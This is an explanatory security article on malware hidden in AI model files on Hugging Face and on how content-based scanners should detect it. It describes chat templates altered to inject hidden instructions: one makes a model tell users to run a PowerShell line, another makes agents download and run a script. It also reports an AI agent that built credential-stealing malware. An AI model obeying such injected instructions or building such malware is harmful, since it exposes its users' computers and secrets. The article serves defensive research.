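|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| B | 4,000 | 6,010 | 10,010 |
| C | 10,016 | 1,984 | 12,000 |

Tensor C ends farthest into the data section, so the file should have 5,024 + 12,000 = 17,024 bytes. If an attacker adds a 3,000-byte program, the file grows to 20,024 bytes and the check detects 3,000 extra bytes. If the attacker first compresses the program to 1,200 bytes, the file grows to 18,224 bytes and the check detects 1,200 extra bytes.

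Mir2k used both forms. One model carried the plain program followed by about half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed the program. The other carried a copy compressed in a format that adds no header of its own. This removed every signature an antivirus program could have recognised, including the `MZ` at the start of a Windows program. The length check works on both copies because it counts the extra bytes without having to identify them.

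Searching the whole file for `MZ` would be a poor substitute. In random data, a given pair of bytes appears about once in 65,536 positions, or roughly 76,000 times in a 5-gigabyte file. A scanner would have to check each match for the rest of a Windows program's structure, and would still miss the compressed copy.

The length check also requires reading only a small part of each file. Malspark's scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories with 2.56 petabytes of weights, but according to Local Model Watch it requested only the headers and the ends of the files. The safetensors library runs a similar check whenever it loads a model. A GGUF checker must allow a small difference in length, since the program that wrote the file may have padded the last tensor too.

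An attacker can also hide data in places the length check misses. Local Model Watch describes two that Malspark tested in the lab. The first is the padding before the weights, which an attacker can expand to megabytes by setting a very large alignment. This also moves D, so the expected length still matches. The second is inside the weights. In a GGUF number type called Q8_0, the loader multiplies each group of stored numbers by a shared scale. If the scale is zero, the resulting weights are all zero, so the stored numbers can be anything. Malspark also made a polyglot by appending a ZIP archive to a GGUF file, but the length check catches this.

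### How the trojan could start

A GGUF file contains one small program that the loader runs, called the chat template. Before each reply, the loader uses it to combine the conversation into a single text for the language model, marking who wrote each part. Templates are written in Jinja, a language for assembling text. As Düzgün explains, loaders written in C++ run them in a restricted engine with no access to Python, where the usual ways of escaping to the operating system don't work. In these loaders, a template can therefore change what the model reads but can't start a program.

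Mir2k's altered templates added a hidden message telling the model to begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. If the user copied and ran that line, PowerShell read the model file's trailing data, which llama.cpp ignored, and started the trojan.

The loader never ran the trojan. Infection required a Windows computer and a user willing to run a command that was usually unrelated to the question. The attack is therefore much less reliable than a malicious pickle, which only needs to be loaded, though people routinely copy commands from language models.

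KIberblick reports that Mir2k uploaded the models on November 22 and 24 with their original templates, then replaced the templates on November 26. A scanner that checked templates only at upload would have found nothing suspicious, but a length check would have found the extra bytes from the start. People who downloaded the models before the change have the trojan on their disks without the instruction that leads to it.

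That probably includes a large share of the downloads. The five repositories had 1,502 downloads at the time of the scan and 2,428 a day later. Mir2k's two models accounted for 1,946 of the later total. Even if all 926 downloads added that day were theirs, they had been downloaded at least 1,020 times before the scan, which took place on the day the templates changed.

The timdedid models targeted AI agents, which are language models with permission to act on a computer. When a user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark could not obtain the script, so its effects are unknown.

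A length check would find nothing in these three models. Changing the format would not prevent the attack, because Safetensors and PyTorch models use the same kind of template, usually in a separate file. Düzgün credits Pillar Security with demonstrating hidden template instructions in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues with testing them on 18 models in 2026. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack that combined a program after the last tensor with a template changed days later.

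### Hugging Face's response

All five repositories were still online on November 27. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day for breaching its content policy. It also cites an independent check that put the downloads at 2,807. KIberblick confirmed through Hugging Face's API that the repositories were disabled.

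On November 29, KIberblick found that one of the timdedid models was still available from Ollama, another service that distributes models, and had 173 downloads. It also found that the file's published SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents, matched the one in Malspark's report.

Local Model Watch labelled the story unconfirmed because it had no official confirmation from Hugging Face. The takedown and the matching hash support Malspark's account of which files were involved, but the description of what the trojan can do still rests on Malspark's own analysis.

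The main correction concerns the headline, which refers to more than 2,400 victims. KIberblick objects that this figure counts downloads rather than people, as Düzgün acknowledges in the text. One person may download a model several times, and many who downloaded these models would not have run the command. The number of infected computers is unknown.

All five repositories advertised models with their safety restrictions removed, often labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated". These models were effective bait because they usually come from someone other than the original developer. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 of them in July 2026, so an unfamiliar account offering one would not have stood out.

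### How common format spoofing is

Several teams have scanned Hugging Face for dangerous models, but none of their totals is a count of disguised files. The teams also used different samples, methods and definitions of "dangerous".

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, took 12,973 model files from the 4,023 most downloaded repositories, loaded them in isolation, and recorded the Python functions and system calls that each one used. Their tool, which Digregorio and colleagues call ModelTracer, flagged 86 files. The researchers checked these by hand and judged 14 malicious. Nine of the 14 contained the same reverse-shell code, while others only ran harmless commands, which suggests that somebody was experimenting. The other 72 flagged files were false alarms, caused by brief network connections to the same computer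 that loaded them.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, covered far more models with a tool called MalHug. It extracts code from pickles and Keras models without running it, then traces how data moves through the code, for example from a saved password to a network connection. They found 91 malicious models in 705,991 repositories. Of the models, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. Some were demonstrations by researchers.

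Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports a much larger number, 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. The company's scanner, Guardian, flagged them while checking files in public repositories for Hugging Face, but it treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the author intended. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in models, and none of those they inspected was malicious.

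The table adds RE-MOAT's test on Hugging Face files and calculates a rate for each scan:

| Scan | Sample | Method | What it counted | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | 12,973 model files | Loaded the files and recorded their calls | 14 malicious files | 108 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 repositories | Analysed extracted code | 91 malicious models | 13 |
| Protect AI | 1.41 million repositories | Looked for any ability to run code | 51,700 models with issues | About 3,700 |
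| Digregorio and colleagues | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files | Loaded the files and compared their system calls with a list | 23 malicious files | 29 |
| Düzgün | 226,310 GGUF repositories | Read templates, headers and file ends | 5 malicious repositories | 2 |

The highest rate is more than a thousand times the lowest, mainly because Protect AI counted what a model could do and the others tried to count attacks. The four lower rates are not directly comparable with each other either, because some are per file and others per repository, and Casey and colleagues chose popular repositories instead of a random sample. An earlier Protect AI count with ModelScan found 3,354 models able to run code among more than 400,000, or about 0.8%. The rise to 3.7% in 2025 does not mean attacks became more common, because Guardian recognises more formats and more kinds of problem than ModelScan.

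These scans mostly found malicious code in its usual format. When Casey and colleagues looked up one of their nine reverse-shell models, Hugging Face's scanner had already flagged its import of `exec`, a function that runs text as code. The model's author had evidently not hidden the pickle from the scanner. Few known attacks have relied on an unusual file structure. Those that did include the two nullifAI models of January 2025 and Mir2k's two GGUF files.

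That small number is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because each scan can find only what its method recognises. MalHug used Fickling and ModelScan to select suspicious models for closer analysis, so any file those tools could not open may never have reached the later steps. The PickleCloak study showed how many such files an attacker could make. Zhao and colleagues also classed GGUF as secure and did not examine it, and Casey and colleagues left `.gguf` off their list of extensions, so neither team could have found a model like Mir2k's, however many the hub held in 2024.

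Malspark's scan, by contrast, covered GGUF files but not pickles. It read only the headers and ends of files, so it could not have found data hidden among the weights. Malspark also removed security tests and research samples by hand, whereas Zhao and colleagues included demonstrations in their total.

### Fake models with ordinary code

Attackers can get many downloads without disguising a file. In October 2026, Pluto Security reported 31 malicious Hugging Face repositories with a total of more than 32,000 downloads, about 13 times as many downloads as Malspark's five repositories had. Antipov (2026) writes in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the repositories were presented as small test versions of Qwen2, a well-known language model, and contained ordinary Python files. If a user turned on `trust_remote_code`, the option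 that lets a repository's own code run, the malicious code started before any model loaded.

Users have legitimate reasons to turn this option on. Siddiq and colleagues explain that new model designs often need code that the standard libraries lack, and give DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a model people load this way.

The most popular of the 31 repositories was downloaded 28,412 times but contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner and disguised it as a Linux system process. Hugging Face's automatic checks missed the threat because the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous formats, and a Python file by itself is neither. The download count again overstates the number of victims, but Pluto Security found other evidence of harm. It saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same time, and estimated that the attacker's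 main wallet had received about $5,000.

Hugging Face deleted the accounts behind the campaign's first wave, but 19 new repositories appeared a few days later. When Antipov's article came out on October 31, a copy of the most popular one was still available from another account.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a different campaign, which JFrog found on November 24. An AI agent had built a fake Llama model to steal passwords and access keys from servers. The model contained malicious Python files, two malicious pickles and a chat template meant to bypass Jinja's restrictions. PyTorch's default weights-only loading blocks the pickles, and the widely used transformers library blocks the template, but some servers run templates without Jinja's restrictions. The agent tested the model on its own machine and accidentally published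 its own keys.

Five hours later the same account uploaded another fake model, this time with no weights. It still had the malicious Python files, but no pickles for a scanner to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Some campaigns use Hugging Face only to advertise malware. In December 2026, *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that pages on both sites were directing people looking for game cheats to a program that steals their data.

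## December 2026: how a content-based detector should work

Renamed pickles, damaged archives and programs attached to valid models all got past scanners because the scanners skipped content that another program could read. A content-based detector has to read all such content for its results to be reliable.

### The requirement

Jana and Shmatikov wrote a version of this requirement for antivirus scanners. Suppose that n programs can open files of a certain format, and that S(x) is the correct reading of file x under the format's specification. If x breaks the specification, program i may still produce a reading of its own, Dᵢ(x), or it may stop with an error. A scanner that doesn't know which program the recipient will use must produce

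- S(x), if x follows the specification;
- every Dᵢ(x) that any of the n programs produces, if x breaks the specification;
- an error, only if none of the programs can read x.

This is slightly too weak for model files. It allows only one reading of a file that follows the specification, although Jana and Shmatikov themselves note that such a file can have several. It also assumes that a program that ends in an error has produced nothing, but a pickle loader may run an attacker's code before it fails.

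A stronger version starts from the loaders. Let L be the set of loaders that may open the file. Two versions of PyTorch count as two loaders, and so do two copies of one version with different settings, because they may read the file differently. Pickle loaders also take optional arguments, such as a text encoding, which Applegate and Kellas list among the features that affect the pickle machine's internal state. For each loader ℓ, let R(ℓ, x) be everything in file x that ℓ interprets before it finishes or fails. Each item in R(ℓ, x) is a stretch of bytes together with the format that ℓ reads it as. Let A(x) be what the scanner has examined, listed in the same way. The requirement is then

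R(ℓ, x) ⊆ A(x) for every ℓ in L.

The scanner must examine everything that any of the loaders would interpret, and must read it in the same format the loader would. For a broken pickle, that includes every opcode that runs before the loader stops. An antivirus program that searches a pickle for known byte patterns does not meet this requirement, because it reads the file as plain data rather than as opcodes.

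Meeting the requirement does not make a verdict correct, since a scanner can read every opcode and still misjudge a function. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) makes a similar point about format checks in general, arguing that a file that passes them has satisfied only those checks.

In practice, nobody who runs a scanner for other people knows all of L, so the rules that follow from the requirement have to assume too many loaders rather than too few.

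### The rules as an algorithm

1. Start with a parser for every format that a loader in L might try. The file's name may add a parser to this list but never remove one.
2. Run every parser on the file, and record which bytes it reads and as what format.
3. If a parser finds a container, extract every member, whatever its name or flags, and apply the whole procedure to each one, within fixed limits on depth, size and time.
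4. If a parser finds instructions, check each one as it comes and save any finding immediately.
5. If a parser fails or reaches a limit, keep its findings and continue with the next parser. Mark the unread part "not analysed", unless every loader for that format would have stopped at the same point or earlier.
6. Mark as "not analysed" any bytes that no parser has accounted for.
7. Report "dangerous" if there are any findings. If there are none but some part is marked "not analysed", report that. Otherwise report "clean". Block every file that is not clean.

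Most parsers will fail on most files, and step 5 keeps these failures from blocking everything. For example, the first byte of a 7z archive is not a pickle opcode, so a pickle parser can reject the archive at once, as Python would. The exception in step 5 is safe only if the scanner's developers know where the loader stops.

Jana and Shmatikov found a case that shows why steps 4 and 5 belong together. They altered a header in an infected Windows help file so that part of the file no longer decompressed. The Windows viewer still opened the part before the damage. Several scanners, including ClamAV, tried to decompress the whole file before scanning any of it, failed, and reported it as clean. The program that calls the scanner can also miss an infection if it discards the results whenever the scanner exits with an error code. Lan and colleagues kept any valid detection that came with such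 a code.

The limits in step 3 protect the scanner. ClamAV 1.5.0 allows at most 100 nested layers because higher settings could cause errors or crashes (ClamAV, 2025). A model scanner can use a much lower limit, since none of the 22 loading paths in the PickleCloak study had more than three layers around the pickle. But an attacker can deliberately make a file exceed any limit, so the scanner must report any file that reaches one as "not analysed".

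Step 6 covers loaders that the scanner's developers did not think of. When Jana and Shmatikov added six random bytes to the end of an infected gzip archive, 8 of 36 scanners missed the virus, although gzip ignores such bytes. A scanner can account for a byte and still allow it. A GGUF file may contain padding, which a scanner can accept if it is short and consists of zeros. A ZIP archive may contain an old member that its directory no longer lists, which the scanner can extract and examine like any other. Weights are harder to account for, because almost any bytes are valid numbers. A scanner can confirm that a loader will treat them as numbers, but it can't rule out hidden data in them.

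### Five files and three checks

The table shows the results of the algorithm and the two simpler tests on five disguised files. Each of the first three files contains a malicious pickle that imports a forbidden function. The GGUF file has a compressed program after its last tensor, as does one of Mir2k's models.

| File | Extension check | Magic-byte check | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pickle named `.bin` | PyTorch model; the PyTorch parser then fails | Pickle from protocol 2; unknown for protocols 0 and 1 | The pickle parser finds the import: dangerous |
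| PyTorch archive with an oddly named pickle | PyTorch model; skips the odd member | ZIP archive; does not look at the members | Extracts every member and finds the import: dangerous |
| PyTorch archive with a bad checksum | PyTorch model | ZIP archive | Notes the checksum, reads on as PyTorch would and finds the import: dangerous |
| Safetensors file with an extra byte | Safetensors | Unknown, because the format has no magic bytes | One byte more than the header accounts for: not analysed |
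| GGUF file with trailing data | GGUF | GGUF | Bytes after the last tensor that no parser recognises: not analysed |

The extension is accurate for four of the five files, so a perfect type detector would have helped with only one of them. The full check blocks all five, the last two without determining what they contain. Hugging Face's library also rejects the safetensors file, so people who use that library lose nothing when the check blocks it.

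The file with the bad checksum is the difficult one, because the full check would find nothing else wrong if its pickle were harmless, as with the Jina AI model that JFrog used in its advisory. Security specialists disagree about what to do with such a file.

### Tolerating or rejecting malformed files

After the picklescan flaws of 2025, Sonatype recommended that scanners keep reading past irregularities in an archive that PyTorch tolerates, and log a warning instead of stopping. PyTorch will open the archive anyway, so a scanner that stops reading it protects nobody unless someone also blocks the file.

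The Python Package Index (PyPI), where developers publish Python software, chose the opposite policy. Python packages often come as ZIP archives called wheels. In August 2025 PyPI began rejecting wheels that different programs might unpack differently, as its *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) explains. It did so because uv, a popular installer, extracted some archives differently from installers that use Python's `zipfile`. The announcement on Python's forum, *PyPI is preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers*, lists duplicate names, differences between the local headers and the central directory, trailing data and invalid framing among the grounds for rejection. PyPI had no evidence that anyone had used such an archive in an attack.

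The uv developers also made their installer stricter. A copy of their patch published by openSUSE, a Linux distribution, shows that uv now checks whether the recorded sizes agree and whether the central directory is at the location given in the end record. These checks now also cover members whose sizes are stored after their data, which uv previously exempted.

Strict checks cause few problems for Python packages. The uv developers tested the latest wheels of the 15,000 most popular packages on PyPI, and all of them passed. Users who have trouble with another package can turn the checks off and report the faulty archive, according to *uv security advisory cve 2025 54368* from Astral, the company that makes uv. The result is less reassuring for older and less popular packages, which may come from unusual tools. It is even weaker evidence for model files, where at least one genuine model has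 a bad checksum. Strict checking would be unworkable for Windows programs if the estimate that up to 68% deviate from their specification is even roughly right.

A tolerant scanner can still pick the wrong one of a member's two names unless it examines the member under both. More tolerant parsers also need more code for unusual cases, and that code can have its own bugs. ClamAV 1.5.0 improved the extraction of malformed ZIP archives and reworked other parts of its ZIP code. In August 2026, its developers fixed two memory errors in that code, both present since 1.5.0 (ClamAV, 2026). The release notes do not link the errors to the more tolerant extraction, so this example only illustrates the risk.

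An operator can follow both policies by separating reading a file from admitting it. The scanner reads a malformed archive as tolerantly as the loaders would and saves what it finds. The site then rejects the archive because it is malformed, even if the scan found nothing. The operator can use the scan results to judge whether the uploader more likely made a mistake or tried to hide something.

This combination works well for new uploads, because the publisher can save the model again and resubmit it. It works less well for a large collection of old models whose publishers may no longer maintain them, or for a mail server, which has no way to get the sender to fix an attachment. In those cases, an operator could reject only files with irregularities that loaders handle differently. This rule would reject a file with a bad checksum, because `zipfile` refuses the file and PyTorch opens it.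 If an old model has a bad checksum but a harmless pickle, rewriting the archive is better than deleting it.

### What Hugging Face and ClamAV do now

Hugging Face uses ClamAV, picklescan, and scanners from JFrog and Protect AI. ClamAV examines the files in a repository each time someone changes it, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, and picklescan lists the imports in pickle files. *Third-party scanner*, Hugging Face's page on the JFrog tool, says that code inside model weights is not always malicious and that JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms. According to Hugging Face, Protect AI's scanner looks for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats.

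The site does not follow the last rule of the algorithm. If ClamAV finds something, visitors see a warning and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file. If a file has neither an "ok" nor an "infected" badge, visitors can't tell whether its scan is pending, is in progress, or has failed.

Qin and colleagues measured how often pickle scans leave this kind of gap. In popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, they found 10,125 files whose extensions suggested that they might contain pickles:

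| Result of Hugging Face's pickle scan | Files |
|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 |
| Caution | 2,998 |
| Unsafe | 21 |
| No valid result, but the file needs pickle | 685 |
| No valid result, and the file does not need pickle | 580 |
| No valid result, and the researchers could not open the file | 1 |

Of the 9,544 pickle models, 685 (7.2%) had no valid result, including one from IBM's Granite project with 2.6 million downloads a month. Blocking all 685 would cause an outcry, but most of the disruption seems avoidable. When the researchers ran picklescan on these models themselves, it completed 98.4% of the scans, which would leave only about 11 models without a result. The missing results therefore probably have more to do with how Hugging Face runs its scans than with unreadable files. But picklescan also flagged 22.8% of the models it scanned, all of them harmless, so a site that blocked every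 file without a clean result would still block roughly 165 of the 685.

Large files may be another gap. According to its documentation, Hugging Face scans every file, but a user wrote in *ClamAV*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, that ClamAV could not scan files larger than 2 GB, and asked how the site dealt with them. If that limit still applies, files above it are "not analysed" in the algorithm's sense and need a different check. For a GGUF file, that check could compare the header with the file's length, which would take little compute.

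ClamAV has two separate ways of handling models. One is the AI model file type that Snyder's change added in version 1.5.0. ClamAV recognises GGUF files by their magic bytes and a version number from 1 to 3. ONNX files have no fixed opening bytes, so ClamAV searches near the start of the file for the name of the program that made it, such as `pytorch` or `tf2onnx`. It doesn't label an ONNX file if the program's name isn't on its list, and whoever makes the file can choose that name.

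Cisco says that ClamAV can now also use virus signatures to detect pickle-related threats in `.pt` and `.pkl` files, and that these signatures work in versions before 1.5 too. The signatures are more useful than the new file type for finding malicious pickles, but Cisco's announcement gives no detection rate.

ClamAV 1.5.0 also lets other programs intervene during a scan, for example after it identifies a file's type. A site could use this to check the length of every file that ClamAV labels as an AI model. A program can also mark one layer of a file as trusted. ClamAV's developers warn that this trust does not extend to the container around that layer or to neighbouring files, and the same rule should apply to model archives.

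### Why no scanner can judge all code

A scanner that satisfies the requirement has read everything, but it may still be unable to determine what the code will do, partly for a mathematical reason. Suppose a scanner, H, could always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether any given program would do harm. One could then write a program, Q, that runs H on Q's own code, then does harm if H outputs "harmless" and does nothing if H outputs "harmful". H would be wrong about Q in both cases, so H cannot exist.

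Alan Turing used this kind of argument in 1936 to prove that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

The proof applies to pickle even though pickle's machine has no loops or conditions and a scanner can follow the opcodes to the end in finite time. A pickle can import a function such as `eval` and pass it any Python program as text, and the proof applies to that program. If the scanner permits only a short list of harmless functions, it can decide whether a pickle is harmful, provided that the functions stay harmless in every combination.

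The proof rules out a scanner that always gives an answer and is right about every program. It still allows a scanner that is right about nearly all the files people share, or one that never passes a malicious pickle but may reject harmless ones. The easiest way to build the second kind is to block every pickle that imports anything, which would also block most PyTorch models. Developers can only choose how to divide the errors among missed attacks, false alarms and files without a verdict.

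A scanner may also lack the information it needs. The timdedid models contained instructions for agents to download a script that Malspark could not obtain, and the owner of a server can change a script after the scan. A scanner can also mislabel what it detects. In a third picklescan flaw that JFrog reported in 2025, a pickle imported an internal class from a submodule of a forbidden Python module. picklescan compared only the full module name with its denylist, so it labelled the import "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". A site that blocked only "dangerous" files would have let the pickle through.

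### Relying less on detection

Shrinking L is the surest way to make the scanner's task easier. A program that loads models can accept a single format and treat everything else as an error. If it passes every file directly to the safetensors library, a pickle with the extension `.safetensors` fails to load, and the scanner has to reproduce only one way of reading the file. JFrog recommends that companies permit only safe formats such as safetensors.

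Requiring safetensors weights works only if the program has no fallback. If it loads a pickle when it finds no safetensors file, an attacker can leave that file out. The main drawback is that people lose access to models that exist only as pickles, unless someone converts them. The requirement also applies only to the weights, so it doesn't change the rest of the repository, including its chat template and any Python files.

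Rewriting goes further by discarding the original file. A program copies only the tensors and the few settings that the model needs into a new file, which leaves out any trailing data. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, rebuilds GGUF files this way without changing the weights, and Düzgün says it cleans all four hiding places that Malspark identified. These include the unused numbers in tensors with a scale of zero, which the tool can replace safely because they don't affect the model.

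Jana and Shmatikov thought that rewriting was no easier than parsing, because a program has to parse a file before it can clean it. Their objection is strong for Word documents, which may legitimately contain macros, but weaker for model weights. If the rewriting program misreads a tensor, the new model may give bad answers, but the file still contains only numbers in the program's own layout. Reading a pickle is itself dangerous, though. The 2023 audit of safetensors found that Hugging Face's conversion script could run an attacker's code, so the conversion needs a restricted loader or an isolated machine.

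A rewritten file can still hold hidden data. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 study that stored malware in the low-order bits of a model's weights, where changes have little effect on the model. A tool that preserves every weight would also preserve the malware. This malware is much less dangerous than a malicious pickle because another program would have to extract and start it. Rounding the weights would probably destroy it, but would also make the model somewhat less accurate.

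The user isolates the loader by running it in a process or virtual machine without passwords, private files or network access, so malicious code has little to steal and nowhere to send it. Scanners need isolation too, especially one that follows the algorithm above, because it exposes all its parsers to every file. The November 2026 release of ClamAV fixed ten vulnerabilities in the scanner. Four could let crafted input corrupt the scanner's memory, and others could fill the disk or keep a scan running forever.

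Isolation protects only what is outside the isolated environment. It would not have stopped Mir2k's attack, in which the model printed a command that the user had to run. If a user ran llama.cpp in a sealed virtual machine but pasted the command into a Windows terminal outside it, the command would still have started the trojan if that computer also had the model file.

A digital signature shows whether a file has changed since its publisher signed it. The publisher computes the signature from the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Hugging Face recommends signed commits, which apply the same idea to changes in a repository. The check would fail if somebody had added a trojan to another company's signed model, but it could pass for a trojan in a model from Mir2k's own account, because Mir2k could have signed the trojan along with the weights.

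The protection also depends on what the signature covers and whether the loader checks it. In CryptoTensors, Zhu and colleagues' extension of safetensors, the publisher signs the header, which contains a separate authentication tag for each encrypted tensor. A loader can therefore detect changes to those tensors too. But publishers may leave some tensors unencrypted, and the design describes no tag for them, so an attacker could apparently change those weights without invalidating the signature. Ordinary safetensors loaders can also open the file, and they do not check the signature.

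The header can also include the location of the public key. A loader that trusts any key specified in the file will accept an attacker's signature, so users have to get the key, or a way of confirming it, from somewhere other than the file.
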